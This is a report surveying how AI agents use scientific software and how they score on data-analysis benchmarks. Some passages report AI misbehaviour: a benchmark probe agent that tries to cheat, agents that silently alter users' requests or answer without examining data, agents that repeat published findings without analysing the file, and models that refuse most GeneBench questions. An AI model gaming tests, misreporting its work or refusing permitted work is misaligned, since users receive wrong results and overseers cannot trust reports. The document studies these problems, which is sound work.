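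Retries help less once the syntax is right. PHITS, a program that simulates how radiation passes through matter, has an input format that resembles the punched cards of early Fortran, and few examples of it are on the public web. *PHITSBench* (Ji and Boriskina, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on writing complete PHITS inputs from descriptions of a physical problem, comparing the results of running them with reference simulations. The model solved none of the 86 tasks unaided. With the manual and a specially written catalogue of rules it solved 57% in one attempt, and agents that could run PHITS solved 66% to 73%. Most of the remaining errors were in choosing and setting up the quantity to record. A simulation with the wrong energy ranges can run without an error, so the agent gets no message to act on.

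The second difference is how familiar models are with the software. Custom code in bioinformatics mostly uses Python, R and well-known command-line packages, which are very common in training data, while MadGraph and PHITS are rare in most models' training data. GPT-5.4 did far better when it could start from an existing PHITS file, making 95% of requested edits and 70% of repairs correctly without extra documentation. A working example can therefore replace part of an interface.

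The models differed too. HEPToolBench tested mostly small models that people can run on their own machines, and none of the four in the Galaxy test. No study has varied the number of attempts, the familiarity of the syntax and the strength of the model separately. A strong agent allowed to run MadGraph would probably correct most `tbar` errors within a step or two, and then typed fields would matter much less. But it would get no error message about a 26 TeV collision, so code should handle conversions like that even if the agent has unlimited attempts.

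A wrapper can be a nuisance when a program already has a good command line. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* reports that 12.9% of spending on runs with MCP tools went to work that was never finished, compared with 2.2% for the command line. The choice of harness made a larger difference than the choice of interface, with costs varying by a factor of 5 to 28 between harnesses. The test covered a single task on a service with a mature command-line program, so the result does not carry over to software like PHITS.

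### Written instructions

Developers can also give the agent better instructions without changing the interface. A *skill* is a package of written guidance, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task needs it. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of 163 skills for research. They record conventions that working code can easily violate, such as how to correct for running many statistical tests at once, or which naming system for genes is authoritative. The library's makers have tested several skills but state that these tests do not validate the whole collection.

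Evidence on whether skills work is mixed. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports results from SkillsBench, a set of 86 tasks in 11 areas of work. Focused guidance of moderate length raised the success rate by 18.8 points, while exhaustive documentation lowered it by 2.9. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) found almost no benefit in software engineering: 92 of 98 skills had no statistically significant effect, and the average pass rate rose from 76.6% to 76.9%. The few useful skills supplied a procedure that the agent would have skipped. The harmful ones led the agent to follow the skill's template over the task's explicit instructions, which lowered the pass rate by up to 17 points.

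The PHITS catalogue helped a great deal, even though it was about 69,000 tokens long and therefore not very focused. The most likely explanation is that instructions help more when the model knows less about the task. GPT-5.4 knew too little about PHITS to write a single correct input, whereas models already know how to do most software engineering.

Skills can also contain checks that the agent runs. LAMMPS is a widely used program for simulating the motion of atoms, and it is easy to make subtle mistakes in its input language. In *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026) asked eight models for scripts to simulate a high-speed collision between two pieces of niobium, their hardest request. Only one of the 80 scripts was fully correct. Across all requests, newer models wrote scripts that passed a syntax check 91% of the time, up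 from 74% a year earlier, so passing the check was weak evidence that a script had the physics right.

Holbrook and colleagues then packaged their syntax checker and a ten-step trial run as a skill. Two models that used it wrote five correct scripts out of six, including for the niobium collision. Six scripts are too few to measure how much the skill helped, but unlike a set of typed fields, this approach keeps the whole native language available.

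### Working through the screen

When scientific software has no usable command line, an agent can use screenshots to see the program and control it with the mouse and keyboard. *OSWorld-Science* (2026) tested 12 models on 146 tasks with programs such as ChemDraw for drawing molecules, QuPath for examining tissue images and SAS for statistics. At each step, the model received the current screenshot and the last five steps, then wrote a few lines of code to move the mouse or type. Most tasks allowed 100 steps. Graders inspected the files and the state of the program at the end and gave partial credit.

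Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 73.7%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 57.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 57.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Galaxy test, scored 50.1%. Results varied enormously between disciplines:

| Discipline | Approximate scores |
|---|---|
| Statistics | 66% to 97% across models |
| Biology | Fable 5.1 96% |
| Brain recordings (EEG) | Fable 5.1 89%, Astra 54%, Opus 5 33%, the rest 15% or less |
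| Medical imaging | Astra 69% |
| Geographic information | Astra 69% |
| Chemistry | Fable 5.1 44%, Opus 5 39%, Sol 20%, eight models 6% or less |
| Linguistics (two tasks) | Astra 100% |

Results for statistics and chemistry probably differ so much because statistical work in SAS or R is done through text commands, while many of the chemistry tasks require the agent to read or draw molecular structures, where one bond in the wrong direction changes the molecule. The small model GPT-5.6 Luna scored 88% on the statistical work for about six cents a task. The agent could also use a command line in 122 of the 146 tasks, so the test doesn't only measure how well agents use a graphical interface. The other 24 tasks could be done only with the mouse and keyboard.

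Most failures were easy to notice. Of the 1,530 runs analyzed, 402 earned full credit and 667 ended without the required file, nearly always because the agent ran out of steps. Another 400 delivered a file with wrong content, which is more dangerous for a scientist who relies on the output.

Opus 5 gave one of the wrong answers when it had to reconstruct a complicated molecule from a drawing. It misread the three-dimensional arrangement at one point, then checked its answer by converting it into other chemical formats and back. The conversions all agreed because each started from the same misreading. Comparing the result with the original drawing could have exposed the error.

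Better instructions also help agents that work through the screen. *ScienceCUA* (2026) describes a system that turns software manuals into skills for these agents. The first version of the skills raised success rates by up to 7.2 points, and revising them after trial runs brought the total gain to as much as 17.1 points. One obstacle was that the manuals often described a different version of the program from the one installed.

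### What a wrapper costs

Somebody has to update any layer between the model and the program when the program changes. For PHITS, that means revisiting a catalogue of about 7,300 lines, which a model drafted from the program's source code and an expert then corrected and extended.

Small mismatches in convention can sharply lower an agent's score. Singh and Vempati wrote both HEPLocalAgent and the benchmark that scored it, yet the two differed on three conventions. For example, the agent wrote `launch ttbar_13tev` where a scorer accepted only `launch`, although MadGraph accepts either. In a separate comparison of 47 cases, the full agent passed 43 when the scoring allowed for these differences and 19 when it did not.

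A wrapper also limits what people can ask for. HEPLocalAgent cannot set the filters on electrons and muons that physicists routinely use, and it cannot represent beams of unequal energy. Take a 7 TeV proton beam against a 4 TeV one. At these speeds the energy available in a head-on collision is

$$E_{\text{total}} = 2\sqrt{E_1 E_2} = 2\sqrt{7 \times 4} \approx 10.6\ \text{TeV}.$$

A carelessly designed wrapper with one energy field could accept 10.6 TeV and simulate two beams of 5.3 TeV. The collision energy would be right, but the particles would travel in the wrong directions relative to the detector, because the real collision has net momentum in the direction of the higher-energy beam. HEPLocalAgent rejects the request, which is correct because it has no field for unequal beam energies.

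It was much less reliable on other difficult requests. Singh and Vempati tried 96 cases where the agent should have stopped because the request was contradictory, ambiguous, unsafe or beyond its abilities. In 57 of them, it dropped, changed or filled in part of the request and went ahead to the approval stage. In 17 of those 57, this altered something the user had explicitly asked for. The agent turned some requests for a series of energies into a single run. The cases were deliberately hard, so ordinary users would see a lower rate. But when this happens, the user receives a valid simulation of something other than what they requested. Typed fields make this error easy because any part of the request without a field is lost.

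More expressive languages still have limits. Jiao and colleagues began with 50 published analyses and excluded five because HepScript could not express their methods. The language also has no way to estimate systematic uncertainties, which every physics result needs. Adding commands would cover more analyses but also give the model more ways to make mistakes.

A wrapper should therefore ask a question or refuse when it has no field for part of a request, instead of choosing a default. HEPLocalAgent cannot yet ask questions, and Singh and Vempati make this a priority for the next version. It does record whether each important value came from the user, the model or a default, and it shows the complete MadGraph file before anything runs. If an expert writes a process in MadGraph's own notation, HEPLocalAgent copies it into that file unchanged, so experts can still use part of the native language.

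## What changes when the tool is another model?

An agent that calls another model gets fewer error messages than one that calls ordinary software. MadGraph stops when it cannot read a command, but a trained model returns an answer for almost any input in the right format, including inputs unlike its training data. For example, a model that outlines tumours in brain scans may draw a neat but wrong outline on a scan from a type of machine missing from its training data, and nothing in the output would reveal the error.

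Agents call specialist models for jobs such as forecasting, outlining objects in images and predicting protein shapes. They also write programs that call a language model on every row of a table, and they start *subagents*, further agents that each do part of the work.

### Specialist models

The basic method dates from 2022 and 2023. Gupta and Kembhavi (2022), in *Visual Programming*, presented VisProg, which answers questions about images and edits them. GPT-3 receives an instruction, along with examples of other instructions and matching programs, and writes a new program without seeing the image. Asked how many people in a photograph are wearing helmets, it might write:

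```text
BOX0=Loc(image=IMAGE, object='person wearing a helmet')
ANSWER0=Count(bbox=BOX0)
```

An interpreter runs the lines in order and keeps each result for later lines to use. `Loc` calls a vision model that draws boxes around objects, while `Count` is ordinary code. If the vision model misses one person, `Count` still counts the boxes correctly, but it returns a number that is too low and still believable.

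Gupta and Kembhavi inspected about 100 samples from each of four tasks. For questions about single images, wrong programs were the most common cause of error, affecting 16% of samples. For true-or-false statements about pairs of images, they estimated that a better vision model could improve performance by up to 24%. Reading the program would not reveal the vision model's errors, but VisProg displays the output of every step. When people used this display to work out what had gone wrong and reworded their instructions, the share of correct image edits rose from 59.8% to 66.4%.

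*ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) uses the same approach with Python programs. *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) lets ChatGPT choose among the many specialist models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. ChatGPT first turns the request into a JSON list of tasks, noting which tasks need the output of others. For each task, ordinary software finds models of the right type, ranks them by downloads and gives ChatGPT descriptions of the top few to choose from, though downloads are weak evidence that a model suits a particular user's data. The software runs the chosen models and passes their outputs to the tasks that need them, and then ChatGPT writes the reply.

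The division of labour has hardly changed. In *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 writes VisProg programs, a model called OWL-ViT locates objects, and another, BLIP, answers questions about them. Agents can also reach specialist models through the same stubs and MCP servers as other tools. A program can then call a forecasting model the same way it calls a database lookup, and both return a number. A schema can require a number, but it can't establish whether the forecasting model was trained on similar series. Developers can have the wrapper check known limits, such as image resolution or series length, and return an error when the input is outside them.

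### A label for every row

Suppose a statistics office asks people who left a job to explain why in their own words, and it collects 50,000 answers in each of two regions. Nobody wants to read them all, so an agent writes a loop:

```python
for row in answers:
    row["laid_off"] = ask_model("Was this person laid off? yes/no", row["text"])
```

The program sends each answer to a language model separately and stores the label. The agent normally sees only the totals. If the schema allows only "yes" and "no", even a blank answer gets one of those labels, so adding "unclear" as an option helps.

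Now suppose that 30% of people in both regions were really laid off. The model recognises 90% of layoffs in region A but only 70% in region B, where many people write in a dialect it handles badly. In both regions it wrongly labels 10% of the other answers as layoffs. If $p$ is the true share, $s$ the share of layoffs that the model recognises and $f$ the share of other answers that it mislabels, the measured share is

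$$sp + f(1-p).$$

This gives 34% in region A and 28% in region B, so a regression of the label on region would find a six-point difference where none exists. With 50,000 answers per region, the standard error is only about 0.3 points, so the false difference would appear highly significant. Collecting more answers would reduce the standard error without correcting the difference.

Equal error rates also cause bias. If $s$ were 90% and $f$ 10% in both regions, a true difference of 10 points would shrink to 8, because the formula multiplies it by $s-f$. The bias can be larger when the label is an explanatory variable. In region A, 79% of the people labelled as laid off had been laid off, and so had 5% of the people labelled as not laid off. Regressing later earnings on the label would give only about 75% of the true effect of a layoff, assuming that the labelling mistakes are unrelated to earnings.

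A hand-labelled random sample can correct this. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues proposed a method called *prediction-powered inference* in 2023. To estimate a share, it takes the average machine label $\hat y$ over all $N$ answers, then adds the average difference between the human label $y$ and the machine label in a separate sample of $n$ answers:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-\hat y_j).$$

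In region B, the second term would add about two points to the machine's 28%. With 500 hand labels alone, the standard error is 2.0 points. Adding the 50,000 machine labels lowers it to about 1.8, roughly the same reduction as 150 more hand labels would give. In region A, where the model is better, the machine labels reduce the error as much as about 540 more hand labels would. Versions of the method also exist for regression coefficients.

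Egami, Hinck and colleagues proposed *design-based supervised learning* in the same year. It replaces each label with

$$\tilde y_i = \hat y_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(y_i-\hat y_i),$$

where $R_i$ is 1 if a person labelled the answer and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the researchers selected it for hand labelling. Suppose a person marks a layoff that the model missed, in an answer with a 1 in 100 chance of selection. Its new value is 100, because it stands in for the similar mistakes that nobody checked. The researchers then run their regression on the new values. They can deliberately check more of the difficult answers, as long as every answer has a known chance of selection above zero.

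Both methods fail if people label only the answers that are easy to find or read. They also treat the human labels as correct, so the labellers' mistakes remain in the result.

### How errors carry forward

If an analysis has 20 steps that each succeed 98% of the time, and failures are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67.$$

HuggingGPT's results are consistent with this kind of compounding over two steps. Across 130 requests, human evaluators rated 78% of GPT-3.5's plans and 84% of its model choices as rational. Multiplying these gives 66%, close to the 63% of requests that the system resolved.

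The 67% figure is too low if the agent corrects some of its mistakes. If it catches and fixes half of them, each step fails 1% of the time and the chance of success rises to 82%. Some mistakes also don't affect the answer, which raises the chance further. Correlation between failures can raise or lower the figure. If one misreading of the data causes all the failures, they occur in the same runs, and up to 98% of runs could succeed. If no run contains more than one failure, only 60% succeed. Errors by a single model often share a cause, such as a misunderstood column, so the true figure is probably above 67% in many analyses. The same misunderstanding can also affect the model's checks of its own work.

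*RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents recover from a wrong value. It used nine workflows from an e-commerce company, with tasks such as recommending products and modelling customers' interests. In one example, a customer watches mostly videos about local football, and a single video mentions blockchain-based fan tokens. An updated profile tool reports the customer's interest as "blockchain" instead of "local sports".

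The researchers replayed each workflow up to a chosen point and gave the agent a correct value, a plausible wrong one or an obvious failure. The agent then continued on its own. They did this at 167 points with ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

| What the agent received | Success rates of the ten models |
|---|---|
| Correct value | 72% to 83% |
| Obvious failure | 51% to 56% |
| Plausible wrong value | 28% to 40% |

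Agents did about 21 points worse when a tool returned a plausible wrong value than when it failed obviously at the same point. They noticed the wrong value in only 21% to 34% of runs, depending on the model. When they noticed it, they completed 66% of tasks if they called the original tool again and 39% if they did not. Some agents recovered the right information but then misused it. One reconstructed the correct timestamps, but then redefined the period it was supposed to examine and chose the wrong comment.

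Agents did worst when the wrong value was a category that was too broad or too narrow, succeeding only 14% of the time. They detected wrong numbers most often, in 34% of runs, but still completed just 22% of those tasks. Errors early in a workflow were also worse than late ones, probably because more steps depended on them. Zhang and colleagues told three of the models to question every tool result before using it. The models detected more errors, but their success rates improved only modestly, and Claude Opus 4.8's did not improve.

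The researchers chose values that were likely to matter, so the study doesn't measure how often silent errors occur in ordinary use. Errors were also easier to correct in the study than they would often be with a specialist model, because calling the original tool again could return the correct value. A specialist model outside its range of competence would often repeat its mistake, so an agent would need a different source of evidence, such as a second method or the raw data.

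### One agent or several

A subagent runs in the same kind of loop as the agent that started it, but with its own prompt. The main agent writes it an assignment and receives a report, which is usually much shorter than the subagent's trace. This keeps the main agent's prompt short, but the report can leave out an assumption that the main agent needed to know. Code can also start subagents in parallel, as in Recursive Agent Harnesses, a system that Patel and colleagues cite.

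Teams make many more model calls than a single agent, so a fair test has to give the single agent comparable resources. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies, mostly of reasoning questions. A team beat one attempt by a single model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the single model could make several attempts. In one of the audited studies, average accuracy was 67.0% for one attempt and 71.5% for five agents that debated their answers. A majority vote among the five agents' first answers scored 74.7%, so the debate lowered accuracy.

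Teams did better in other tests that used similar amounts of computation. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that debate beat repeated attempts with voting by 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, although Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found debate 1.5 points behind on the same exam. *ClinicalAgents* (2026) reported a larger gain for its own clinical decision system, which scored 5.2 points higher than a vote among seven runs while using 22% of the tokens.

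When agents use tools, results depend on whether the work divides naturally. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from 2024 and 2025, both as single agents and in four kinds of team, with the same limit on total steps.

| Task | One agent | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% |
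| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% |

In financial analysis, agents could study different sources at the same time, but in Minecraft each step depended on the last, and teams wasted steps on assignments such as checking an inventory that every agent could already see. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) compared seven workflows under the same step limits, but the workflows still used different numbers of tokens.

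Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than one agent on tasks where the single agent scored above about 45%. *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of data analysis, fits this pattern. It tested seven models on 1,514 questions about files, databases, documents and web pages. In the team version, a planner assigned work to specialist subagents and another model checked their results. For Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the team lowered accuracy by an average of 5 points and cost 1.7 times as much.

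GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 gained an average of 22.8 points when they worked in a team with a planner, at four times the cost. Alone, GPT-5.5 answered 54% of the questions without using any tool, although its instructions told it to compute answers from the data. The planner made it examine the data first. Sourati and colleagues then forced a single GPT-5.5 agent either to act before answering or to make as many calls as the team. This closed at most 37% of the gap, because the agent tended to run one action and then repeat its original answer. The extra calls therefore don't explain most of the gain, but the team was correcting a tendency to answer without examining the data, which the strongest models didn't have.

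A team can also score higher by finishing more tasks, without analysing the data any better. In *ST-Bench* (2026), a test of scientific data analysis, GPT-5 alone scored 11.0 out of 100 and the best trained team workflow scored 32.0. On tasks that produced usable results, the strongest teams met about the same share of the accuracy targets as GPT-5 alone.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the best result for teams at an equal budget in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They compared 100 agents working alone with 100 agents split into ten separate teams of ten that shared notes. Each agent was based on Qwen3.8-27B and had 12 hours, and a scoring program picked the best result. The teams scored higher on 10 of 12 tasks, including one in hydrogeology (by 22%) and one in geophysics (by 5%). On four of the tasks, the researchers also tried a single team of 100,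 which did worse than the ten small teams.

Their explanation is that, with a budget of $B$ agents in teams of $k$, the expected best score is roughly

$$\mu_k + \sigma_k\sqrt{2\ln(B/k)},$$

where $\mu_k$ is a team's average score and $\sigma_k$ is how much scores vary between teams. Sharing notes raises the average, and running several teams gives more chances of an unusually good result. With one big team, the second term is zero. Versions with a manager who assigned the work did worse than teams without one.

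This method needs a program that can score every attempt, which few ordinary analyses have. A program can score a proposed underground structure by how well it fits the measurements, but it can't rank 4.6% above 7% as an unemployment figure unless somebody has specified which quantity to compute. For most data analysis, it therefore makes sense to start with one agent and add subagents only when parts of the work can proceed separately, such as searching different sets of documents.

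## How well do agents now perform on realistic analysis tasks?

By November 2026, the best agents completed about three-quarters of the tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, a hard test built from researchers' own work, up from 30% in August. Scores on some other tests have risen much more slowly, and agents still fail most tasks in several of them, including one on building financial models in spreadsheets.

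### How researchers build and score the tasks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for marking the answers. The first benchmarks for data analysis used short problems. *DS-1000* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2022) took 1,000 coding problems from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and the best model of the time solved 43.3%. *DSBench* (2024) used questions from financial-modelling competitions, and the best agent answered about 34% correctly. *ScienceAgentBench* (2024) turned 44 published papers into 102 programming tasks, and the best result was 42.2%. These models are several generations old, so their scores don't show what agents can do now.

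Researchers at Stanford University lead Terminal-Bench-Science, whose first release, version 0.1, has 70 tasks. In one, the agent must use a summer of satellite images to classify 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet by how they drained, following an expert's written rules. In another, it must measure how far immune cells lie from the edge of melanoma tumours and determine whether the distances differ between patients who responded to treatment and those who did not. A few tasks fall outside data analysis, including three in formal mathematics.

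Scientists proposed 920 tasks, of which reviewers approved 464, contributors built 386, and 70 were released. Reviewers checked that each task was scientifically realistic, that a program could mark it, and that the best agents could not already solve it easily. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* describes trial runs with a reference solution, strong agents, and an agent that tries to cheat. These runs test whether a task is solvable and whether an agent can pass without doing the work.

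In each run, the agent works in a closed environment and submits files, such as a table of results or a program. Tests the agent cannot see then check the files in a separate environment. The main score, the *resolution rate*, is the percentage of runs that pass.

### At least one right, or all of them

Because an agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next, researchers often run each task several times. Suppose an agent makes $n$ runs at a task and $c$ of them are correct. The estimated chance that at least one of $k$ runs is correct, called *pass@k*, is

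$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs out of $n$. The estimated chance that all $k$ are correct, written *pass^k*, is

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

If 3 of 10 runs are correct and three of the ten are chosen at random, the chance of getting at least one correct run is $1 - 35/120$, or 71%, because 35 of the 120 possible choices contain only wrong runs. The chance that all three are correct is $1/120$, or 0.8%, because only one choice contains all three correct runs.

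A simpler method would treat 30% as the agent's true success rate and calculate $1 - 0.7^3 = 66\%$ and $0.3^3 = 2.7\%$. These estimates are biased when $n$ is small, but the formulas above avoid the bias if the runs are independent.

Pass@k suits tasks where there is a way to identify the correct run afterwards. The Codex model of 2021 was useful at a hundred attempts per problem because unit tests could reject the failures. A person who asks an agent for an unemployment rate three times and gets three different figures has no such test. Pass^k is more relevant to that person because it measures how consistently the agent succeeds.

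The resolution rate alone does not show how often all three runs of a task succeed, or how often at least one does. GPT-6 Astra passed 143 of its 210 runs on Terminal-Bench-Science (68.1%). If it had the same chance of success on every task, all three runs would succeed on about 32% of tasks and at least one would succeed on about 97%. If it always solved some tasks and never solved the others, both figures would be about 68%. Someone deciding whether to trust a single run would want to know which of these cases is closer to the truth.

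### Terminal-Bench-Science since August

When the benchmark came out in August 2026, Terminal-Bench reported a top score of 30.0%, by Claude Opus 5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and by late October Snorkel AI's leaderboard listed it at 68.1%. Developers also run the benchmark themselves. The table compares the leaderboard's scores with the developers' own, which come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Buntz's *Anthropic doubles a science benchmark score with Fable 5.1* (2026).

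| Model | Released in 2026 | Leaderboard | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 21.4% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.0% | 29.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 40.0% | 52.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 68.1% | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 63.3% | 58.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | – | 74.6% |

Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic offers with fewer safeguards, scored 75.3%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), it scored 9 points more than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost. Its score is therefore either 73.6% or 77.1%, depending on which of GPT-6 Astra's two scores OpenAI used for the comparison. OpenAI calls the result a new high, which fits 77.1% better.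 Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, also ranks OpenAI first on this benchmark in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

The leaderboard gives GPT-6 Astra's score a standard error of 3.2 points, which is what you get by treating all 210 runs as independent. But there were three runs at each of 70 tasks, and runs at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. The error is therefore larger if the score is used to predict performance on other tasks of the same kind. If the three runs always agreed, there would be only 70 independent results and the standard error would be 5.6 points. So a gap of four or five points between two models is weak evidence that one is better at science in general.

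The leaderboard also breaks the scores down by field.

| Field | Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 19 | 59.6% | 54.4% | 38.6% |
| Physical sciences | 17 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 37.3% |
| Earth sciences | 8 | 79.2% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Mathematical sciences | 17 | 80.4% | 76.5% | 41.2% |
| Engineering | 9 | 70.4% | 63.0% | 48.1% |

The two strongest models did best in mathematics, though Astra did about as well in the Earth sciences, and both were weaker in the life and physical sciences. Most of the other differences are too small to interpret. Opus 5.5 leads Astra in the physical sciences by a single run, and the Earth sciences have only eight tasks.

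Running GPT-6 Astra on the whole benchmark cost $4,997, or about $24 a run. Claude Opus 5 cost $6,990 and passed fewer than half as many runs. Cheap models did surprisingly well in some fields. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash matched Opus 5's score of 27.5% in the physical sciences and cost $119 to run, while Opus 5 cost about $1,850.

### Why Claude Fable 5.1 has two scores

Anthropic reports a score of 52.6% for Fable 5.1, but the leaderboard lists 40.0%. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 12.6 points, since the standard error is about 3.4 points on one score and 3.5 to 4.5 on the other. For each of the other models, the two scores differ by less than 5 points.

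The reason doesn't seem to be *effort*, a setting that controls how much a model reasons and works before it finishes, because both scores come from the highest setting. OpenAI instead reports each model's best score at any effort setting. Choosing the best of several noisy results raises a score slightly, so it helps to check the effort setting before comparing figures from different companies.

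The harness is a more likely cause. The leaderboard ran Fable 5.1 in Claude Code with three runs per task, while Anthropic used its own setup. According to a summary by Tabbit, Anthropic compared the two setups for Opus 5 and Fable 5 and considered the differences noise. Opus 5.5 scored higher in Claude Code than in Anthropic's test, so Claude Code isn't worse for every model. But a harness can greatly affect a particular model's score. R&D World reports that Opus 4.8 rose from 74.6% to 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a related test of general computing tasks, when Anthropic changed the harness.

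Safeguards can also lower a score. Fable models send flagged questions about biology and cybersecurity to a weaker Claude model, but developers who use Anthropic's API have to set up this fallback themselves. The score also depends on how testers count these runs. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a score of 85.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 when tasks solved with another model's help count as passes, and 79.0% when they don't.

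However, blocked biology questions probably don't explain much of the gap on Terminal-Bench-Science. They would have lowered Fable 5.1's score most in the life sciences, but it scored 38.6% there, close to its overall 40.0%. The exact cause is unclear, but it could be a difference in time limits or other settings.

Even the leaderboard doesn't compare models under identical conditions, because it runs GPT-6 Astra in Codex and the Claude models in Claude Code. As Epoch AI explains for the original Terminal-Bench, each score measures a combination of model and harness. Such scores are useful for choosing a product, since the buyer will use the two together, but less useful for working out which model is better at analysis.

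### Smaller gains on other tests

GPT-6 Astra outscores older models on two data analysis tests, but it still fails most of the tasks. OpenAI introduced GeneBench, a test of multi-step analysis of genetic data, in April 2026. On GeneBench Pro, a related test, Astra scored 37.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3%. The same two models were more than 40 points apart on Terminal-Bench-Science. OpenAI left the Fable models out of this comparison because they refuse most of the questions. On OpenAI's internal data science tasks, Astra scored 40.9%, Claude Fable 5 scored 34.7% and Sol scored 30.5%.

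Agents are also weak at business analysis. On MBABench 2.0, where agents build financial models in spreadsheets, Snorkel AI lists a top score of 15.8% of the 101 tasks, by GPT-6 Astra in Codex. Fable 5.1 scored 7.9%. The best score was 25.1% on a separate test of financial work that requires gathering evidence and following rules as well as calculation. Both sets of results predate Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which may do considerably better.

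At the other extreme, Claude Opus 5.5 beat the experts' solutions on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026). The agents started from a working program and had up to 12 hours to improve it before hidden tests measured the result. They didn't have to decide what the program should calculate, which is the decision that went wrong in the unemployment example. Success at improving existing programs may therefore not carry over to choosing the right analysis.

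The scores can't be combined into one success rate for data analysis, because each benchmark selects and marks tasks differently. The four models in the Galaxy study, including GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged about 87% on CompBioBench, but Sol scored 22.4% on Terminal-Bench-Science a few months ago. Anyone who wants to know how an agent will do on a particular job will learn more from testing it on twenty past jobs with known answers than from any of these scores.

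### Long analyses

Analysts often work through a dataset over many requests, each of which depends on earlier answers. The LongDS benchmark tests agents on 68 long analyses of this kind. The best model scored 48.45%, and accuracy fell by nearly 47 points between early and late turns. In SciAgentGym, which gives agents scientific tools, GPT-5's success rate similarly dropped from about 61% on short tasks to 31% on long ones.

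An agent's performance is likely to fall somewhat over a long session even if it stays equally careful, because early mistakes carry forward into later turns. Agents may also get worse as the prompt fills up, by losing track of a filter or a unit that the user set an hour earlier. Checking early results before building on them would reduce carried-over mistakes, while better notes and shorter prompts would help agents keep track of instructions. A benchmark that measured these two effects separately would therefore be more useful than one that reports only the total fall.

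The SciAgentGym result is probably out of date as a measure of what agents can do. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and the newest agents finish about three-quarters of the Terminal-Bench-Science tasks, on which GPT-6 Astra averaged 11 million tokens per run. The LongDS score may be out of date for the same reason. It is harder to tell whether accuracy still falls as a user keeps adding requests, because Terminal-Bench-Science gives the agent one complete assignment and marks the end result.

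### Reproducing published findings

A published paper with public data provides a task for an agent and an answer to check its result against. The easiest such task is to rerun the paper's original code. In *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), agents had to do this for 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine, then answer questions about the output. The best agent solved 21% of the hardest tasks, where it had to install the software and work out how to run the code.

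Newer models have exceeded that result. In December 2025, Kapoor declared the benchmark solved after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% in Claude Code. The same model scored 42% in the benchmark's own harness. Checking the failures by hand raised the 78% to 95%, because the automatic marking had rejected correct answers. In this case, changing the harness and correcting the marking raised the score more than many new models do.

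Rerunning code does not require the agent to choose a statistical method. Writing the program from scratch, given the data and a description of the analysis, is harder and closer to an analyst's job. RECLAIM also tests agents on published findings, and *AI coding agents can reproduce social science findings* (June 2026) reached the conclusion in its title. Newer models may raise the success rate but wouldn't overturn this positive result.

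A successful reproduction shows that an agent can get the number in the paper. If the original researchers dropped the wrong rows, an agent has to make the same mistake to pass. The agent may also have read the paper during training. Bertran and colleagues saw agents repeat published findings without analysing the file, so researchers need to check that the agent's code produced the number. They can also change the data slightly and see whether the answer changes as it should.

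### Faulty answers, leaked answers and hard tasks

Benchmarks also contain mistakes. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* describes fixes to 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Some relied on outside software that had since changed, some gave too little time or computing power for a valid solution to finish, and some had instructions that did not match the tests.

If a share $e$ of tasks has faults that make correct work fail, an agent whose work is correct a fraction $a$ of the time will score about

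$$a(1-e).$$

If 10% of a benchmark's tasks are faulty, a perfect agent scores 90%. These faults mattered little when the best agent scored 30%, because most failures were the agent's own. At 75%, they could account for up to 10 of the 25 points lost. A wrong answer key can also match a plausible mistake, so that a careless agent passes.

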